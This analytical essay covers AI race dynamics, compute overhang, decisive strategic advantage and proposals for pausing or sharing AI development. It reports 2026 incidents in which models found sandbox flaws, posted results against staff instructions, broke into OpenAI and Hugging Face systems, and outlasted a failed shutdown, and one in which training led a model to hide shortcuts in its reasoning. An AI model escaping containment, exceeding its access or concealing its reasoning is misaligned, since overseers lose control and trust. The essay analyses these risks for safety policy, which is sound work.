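Having more developers is an advantage if the main problem is finding faults, but a disadvantage if one careless release can cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular fault. If they test independently and share their results, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. Now suppose each independently has a 10 per cent chance of skipping the tests. The chance that at least one skips them is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

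The first figure is also too optimistic for real companies. Leading developers use similar methods, so they may share the same blind spots. They also don't always publish what they find. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised to publish such information at an international summit in Seoul a year earlier. Google said it had tested the model before release, but its rivals could learn little from the tests without seeing them.

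Outside testers, as well as competitors, can provide independent checks on AI systems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If outside testers get enough access, a world with only a few developers can have many of the same checks as one with many. But unlike a rival with its own models, outside testers depend on the developers for that access.

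The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* set out a case for moving ahead while there were still few developers. Its two writers didn't work at OpenAI and weren't fully convinced by the case. They wanted to reconstruct the reasoning behind Altman's view that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow.

They first argued that AI companies would find it easier to coordinate right away than later. Only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI could be very dangerous. Training also needed so much computing power that everybody could tell who was doing it. If a safety test revealed a dangerous ability, these companies might agree to slow down. Later there could be more companies, some of them Chinese and some less cautious.

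The other part of the argument concerns *compute overhang*, meaning computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If a large stock builds up, somebody can suddenly train a much stronger system. Using the stock as it becomes available brings AGI closer but makes a jump less likely. The writers thought this tradeoff could be worthwhile, because a month during takeoff might be more useful than a month before it. Researchers could study very powerful systems by then, and governments would be responding to dangers they could see.

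A commenter applied this reasoning to a pause in AI development. If better hardware and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress, and hardware keeps improving during the pause, then a six-month pause adds six months now and removes about three months later. The pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If so, the pause would gain six months now but lose the equivalent of 30. But nobody has measured the ratio, and the calculation assumes that developers use all the extra hardware as soon as the pause ends.

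Another objection was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can really choose only whether to speed up. The commenter who made this point still thought that speeding up might be right, and imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 1 per cent if companies hold back and zero if they speed up. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5 per cent to 50. Averaged across the two worlds, the chance of survival is 25 per cent if companies speed up and 3 per cent if they don't.

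With these figures, speeding up is better unless the first world is at least 98 per cent likely. That result depends almost entirely on the assumed rise from 5 to 50 per cent, for which the commenter offered no evidence. If speeding up mostly makes rivals hurry and leaves alignment researchers further behind, it could lower the chance of survival in both worlds.

The argument from coordination has also weakened since it was first made. Chinese companies now train models close enough to the frontier that an agreement among Western companies alone would not hold for long. Another argument was that if one company withholds a system, another may soon deploy something similar. That is often true, but any company can use it to justify a release, including the one everyone else is worried about.

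### Failures and fixes in 2026

OpenAI gave an encouraging example in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one test it spent an hour finding a flaw in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It then posted its results on a public website, following the benchmark's rules, although staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

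OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour. The company noticed it because only some staff had access and others were monitoring the model. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, since each one can look harmless by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards over the next several weeks.

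In this case the failures came early, people noticed them, and OpenAI had time to respond. But the replayed tasks came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so the results are better evidence that it could fix this model than that the fixes would work on a stronger one.

OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on the tests built from real incidents made it behave more safely in actual use. This is some evidence that the repairs worked outside the tests, though still only for the same model.

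Some repairs make the next failure harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

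Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have made the penalty look much more effective than it was. Training had rewarded the model for leaving something out, so the model didn't need a long-term plan to deceive anybody. Google found the problem and gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Now that Google has published the figures, other developers can learn from the accident too.

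OpenAI's experience over the rest of the summer was less reassuring than its July report. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

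On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited this incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and was tightening its sandboxes and network restrictions.

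About a month later, on 20 September, another model got through. It was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and used a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

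OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI added that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that its strongest models continually test the barriers.

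Over the summer OpenAI got better at noticing these failures, but models kept getting past its barriers in new ways. In September it cut off access to the live internet, a more general response than its earlier ones because it closes many gaps at once, including some that nobody has found. But developers get less experience of how a model behaves online when it trains offline.

The September breach happened during training, before OpenAI had deployed the model to anyone. Iterative deployment assumes that developers can build a system safely and then decide how widely to release it. If a model can do harm while they are training it, limiting its release comes too late. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the breach, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.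 OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants.

This brings back some of the advance caution that OpenAI had linked to a discontinuous world. Engineers can make a convincing safety case for an aircraft partly because the next one will obey the same physics. OpenAI acknowledged that this is harder for AI because of the "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability. Lessons from earlier models can still support a safety case, but only if someone shows that they apply to the new model.

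OpenAI can't make its rivals follow the same rules. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has also called on governments to change companies' incentives and help them monitor one another. One company can stop alone for 11 days without falling far behind, but if a future fault takes six months to fix, it will need either a long lead or a reason to trust that its rivals will wait.

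## Whether gradual progress can still give one project a decisive lead

Christiano thought that it would be hard for one project to get far ahead in a fast-moving world. But the same speed would make any lead more valuable, and Daniel Kokotajlo based the main counterargument on this. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed that Christiano was right about gradual progress, but still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

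He thought this mattered because an unaligned AI inside the leading project might take over, or a project that had aligned its AI might choose not to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. Earlier advocates of a decisive project had hoped for something like the second outcome.

### Thirty years at a faster pace

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that an industrial power would have needed to be about 30 years ahead of everyone else to conquer the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in the world of 1910, it would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating all the other countries combined.

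If technology changes at *s* times the industrial pace, the same amount of progress takes 30/*s* years. A three-year lead would then be enough at 10 times that pace, and a lead of less than four months would be enough at 100 times. No industrial power ever got 30 years ahead of its main rivals, but technology companies often lead by months or a few years.

To show how a project could keep such a lead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each make discoveries and decide whether to publish them. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project with the most private ones is ahead, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. This was his answer to the objection that one project could never produce more innovations than everybody else combined.

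He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because the people involved would still be humans working in ordinary organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't think a leader would have to reveal its best work to make money, since DeepMind was then losing around a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying. Britain had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to keep secret than one AI project.

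One reader doubted the German example because Germany in 1939 depended on fuel, steel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. An AI project might have a similar problem, since it would have to get its chips and electricity from a less advanced world. The reader added that the United States invaded Afghanistan with roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons and still suffered a political defeat.

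Another critic pointed out that the 30-year figure came from large countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year made up about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double nearly 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later.

Christiano's main objection was that a project needs to trade. Companies pay to use one another's private technology, and a company that refused to sell anything would soon have less money, less computing power and less access to other people's inventions. But companies can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now sell access to their models while keeping the weights and training methods private, so they lose less through secrecy than Christiano suggested.

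### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem that the critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), which he had posted by January 2021, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a project's lead. One is the number of ideas it is ahead by, and the other is the time its rival would need to catch up. When everyone innovates faster, a rival needs less time to catch up on the same number of ideas.

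Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, so the rival is three years behind. If public research then makes the rival ten times as productive, it can find 300 ideas in less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 private ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens to two projects if both keep all their ideas secret. Research that anybody can use is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

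This undermined the argument that leads like today's could become decisive. If a project makes only a small share of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the 20th century. One reader thought the essay's central claim survived, because a decisive lead was still possible. Kokotajlo agreed that it was possible, but said the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that one project is less likely to gain a decisive lead when progress is more widely shared.

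He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. The leader might attract more talent and investment, collect more data from its users, or lobby for regulations that kept competitors out. He also thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. After the correction, the argument depended mainly on how much of the world's progress happened inside the leading project.

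Christiano had already accepted that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as technology sped up, but he was more doubtful about companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism, with AI's help. He usually imagined the company's AI taking control of the company first.

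By 2020, people in this debate were also distinguishing how fast progress is from whether it is continuous and how much calendar time it takes. A jump favours a single project most if it comes just before AGI, or if the first AGI then improves itself very suddenly. An earlier jump matters much less, since rivals have time to catch up. Without any jump, a short takeoff might still give one project a decisive lead, because a company or government can keep a secret for at least a few months. If progress is smooth and takes many years, other projects will probably have AI nearly as powerful as the leading project's and be able to stop that project.

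### When AI does the research

Automated research could repair Kokotajlo's argument by moving most progress inside the leading project. As long as AI companies rely heavily on published research, progress helps all of them. If a company's own AI makes most of its discoveries, rivals without that AI benefit much less.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" based on this idea. Its supporters expect AI to take over nearly all AI research, after which a project's rate of progress will depend on how good its best AI is. They expect the first project to reach this stage, even by a little, to extend its lead until nobody can catch up. The leader could then use AI to develop weapons, drone swarms or cyberattacks that disabled its opponents' defences with little loss to itself.

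Kokotajlo's example of two cars shows a gap in this reasoning. A rival three months behind will reach the same stage three months later and speed up in the same way. To win for good, the leader has to do something decisive in those three months or prevent the rival from following. Its chances depend on how much progress it can make in that time.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a model of gradual AI progress. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. But he gave a 10 per cent chance that this step would take less than three months, a 25 per cent chance that it would take less than a year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years.

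None of this required a sudden jump in capability. Davidson guessed that the more capable AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Spending was rising quickly, and chips and algorithms were improving quickly, so developers might achieve that increase in a few years. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research shortened the period by a factor of about 2.5.

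Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation of how quickly AI software might improve once AGI arrives. It assumes that 20,000 skilled researchers were doubling the software's efficiency every two years, or once per 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy improvements will be gone, and a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of its training computers. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though the quoted estimate is about a month.

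They might spend much of that time waiting, however. A training run that takes four months delays the results by four months, however many researchers there are, and AI software can't make new chips without factories. Davidson represented such bottlenecks with a standard formula from economics. In a simplified version, where research depends equally on thinking (*L*) and computing power (*C*), the amount of research is

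(½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily thinking and computers can replace each other in research. Davidson used −0.5. With that value, 100 times as much thinking with the same computers produces only about 3.3 times as much research, and even unlimited thinking produces no more than four times as much. If ρ is very close to zero, 100 times as much thinking produces about ten times as much research.

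Davidson's full model has 16 main parameters and many smaller ones, most of them educated guesses. When Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried different values, most still led to an intelligence explosion, but Davidson's "conservative" settings did not. The model is more useful for showing what a fast takeoff depends on than for predicting whether one will happen.

In 2025, researchers at Forethought, where Davidson now works, examined a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI keeps improving AI software without more chips. Better software increases a developer's research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. They thought the increase in research effort could plausibly outweigh the growing difficulty, which would make progress accelerate.

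Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the research effort it provides, and the first doubling takes six months. If two developers follow the same path but one starts six months later, the leader will be twice as capable as its rival when the rival starts.

| Work needed for each new doubling | Months taken by the first five doublings | Leader's advantage after its fifth doubling |
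|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9 | About 5.5 times as capable |
| 2 times as much | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 times as capable |
| 2.5 times as much | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7, 14.6 | About 1.3 times as capable |

The rival is six months behind in every row. In the first row, each improvement speeds up the next, and the lead becomes much more valuable. All the doublings together would take only two years, so in practice progress would have to hit some other limit. In the last row, each improvement slows the next, and the leader's advantage gradually disappears, even though AI does the research in both cases.

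The example leaves out copying. In the first row, a rival that stole the leader's model would gain more than two doublings at once, and it would gain even more by stealing the model later.

### Faster research and short public leads

There is now some evidence of how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

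Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents now did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue, so research did not necessarily go four times as fast. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of research activity.

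OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, in a second post, *Research acceleration*. Its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those in writing the code that runs finished models. Such weaknesses can hold up a whole project, because people have to do the remaining work at their usual speed.

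The evaluation group METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on a combined index of tests until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast.

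METR got results between 1.1 and 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. Most of the tests had clear goals and checkable answers, so the results may overstate progress on less tidy work. METR didn't think faster growth in training compute could explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed, and stressed how uncertain that was.

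Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This surprised them because, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent.

All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that would make a company prefer having it and no human researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some of the methods simply extend recent trends, and one relies on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.

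The same group has overestimated the speed of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025, the first year of their scenario *AI 2027*, ran at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

Faster research at one company is also little evidence of a lead unless its competitors are slower. If one lab makes progress 1.9 times as fast as before and its rival continues at the old pace, the lab gains nearly 11 months of ordinary progress on the rival each year. If the rival has sped up by a factor of 1.7, the lab gains only about ten weeks.

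The leads visible to outsiders have been short. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months, and Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs publication Lawfare in August that American companies were about six months ahead of China.

A six-month lead would amount to 30 years of industrial-era progress only if the world changed 60 times as fast as it did then. AI progress at twice its former rate falls far short of that.

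These public leads may matter less than hidden ones, because the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released. A company whose best model greatly speeds up its research has a good reason to keep that model to itself. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff for this reason. Two companies whose products are a few months apart could have a much larger gap between their internal systems, or no gap at all. METR's study shows that outsiders can investigate progress inside a lab, but comparing several labs would require similar access to each.

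Research can be fast while public leads stay short if several companies are speeding up together. In that case, Kokotajlo's correction still applies, and each company has to speed up its research just to keep its lead. The old argument for a decisive project would become much stronger if one company automated nearly all its research several months before the others and each improvement then sped up the next.

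### One project, sabotage or delay

Before 2018, people who expected one project to gain a decisive lead usually wanted a careful project to win, but those who expect such a lead today draw very different conclusions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stayed closest to the old advice in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in less than a year. He believed the resulting superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States and its allies to build it before China did, and expected the American government to take charge of the work.

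He considered security essential to this plan. Without much better protection, he warned, American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. If, just before an intelligence explosion, China stole an AI that could do AI research, America's advantage in human talent would no longer matter. The United States might then skip safety work to stay ahead, whereas a secure lead would give it time to be careful.

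Under Aschenbrenner's plan, people would have to trust a government instead of the small group of researchers in the older plan. Amadori and colleagues point out that a democracy could win the race and still stop being one. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could overrule the courts and the legislature, and an engineer who had hidden a back door in it might be able to seize power from the elected government.

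Forethought researchers examined part of this plan in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western projects would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it might make China race harder. A single project could have stronger security, but it would also be a more attractive target. They worried most that merging would concentrate too much power, and concluded that it was probably a bad idea. Drexler had noticed the same tradeoff between making AI easier to control and keeping organisations able to check one another.

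In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would not wait for the leader to win. They proposed a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which a state that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence could sabotage the rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. A state that expects this response has a reason not to pursue a decisive lead openly.

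The threat depends on rivals knowing how close the leader is and being able to stop it in time. Rivals can easily find and damage large data centres, but software progress is harder to see, and in a software intelligence explosion the most important advances could happen on computers the leader already has. A nervous government might therefore attack before it had good evidence that its rival was close.

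The AI Futures Project takes the possibility of a runaway lead as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but wants governments to prevent it. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and in the subtitle the group calls it the least bad plan they know of.

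Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario compares five plans. The United States could race at full speed, slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, or slow down and sabotage China's programme. It could instead agree with China to shut down the development of superintelligence, or to continue cautiously and in the open. He prefers the last. He argued that even if a company controlled its superintelligence perfectly, its head might be able to control the American government too. He also thought it would be "cold comfort" to a country like India if the only companies near the American ones were Chinese.

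Under his preferred plan, countries would send all new AI chips to two kinds of data centre. One kind would only run finished models for customers, whose questions would stay private, and slow connections between the chips would make it very inefficient for training. The other kind would do research and train new models, and inspectors from several countries would make sure all its work was recorded and published. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous methods, and neither government would have to take the other's word that it was following the rules.

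Publishing the research would also help other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo sees as an advantage. In his two-car comparison, the agreement would bring back the wind that pushes both cars. In 2019 he had argued that a leader could win by keeping its discoveries secret, but seven years later he proposed ending that secrecy.

Delaying AI development by agreement could make a later race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Data centres would have kept growing, so the world might by then have 100 times as much computing power for AI, a build-up Davidson has compared to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, so 100 times as much would make it about ten times as fast. At that speed, the step from fully automated research to superintelligence might take about five weeks instead of a year.

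The scenario's solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. If the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy every data centre built under it and return to roughly the computing power they started with. Shutting down AI development completely would avoid the build-up but would also make cheating more rewarding. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would hardly matter if open projects had millions, but it might take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

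Lifland and colleagues made a more urgent appeal in November, because they now expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. They called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They warned that China would probably be able to steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps its weights. If so, an American company that hurried to build one might give its main rival the same AI.

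Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have included serious regulation inside the United States before any deal with China, because domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that politicians would stop at regulation. The reader argued that if politicians came to believe superintelligence was close and dangerous, they would probably take over the AI companies, and could use the Defense Production Act to do so. The United States would then have a single national project, which the plan is meant to avoid.
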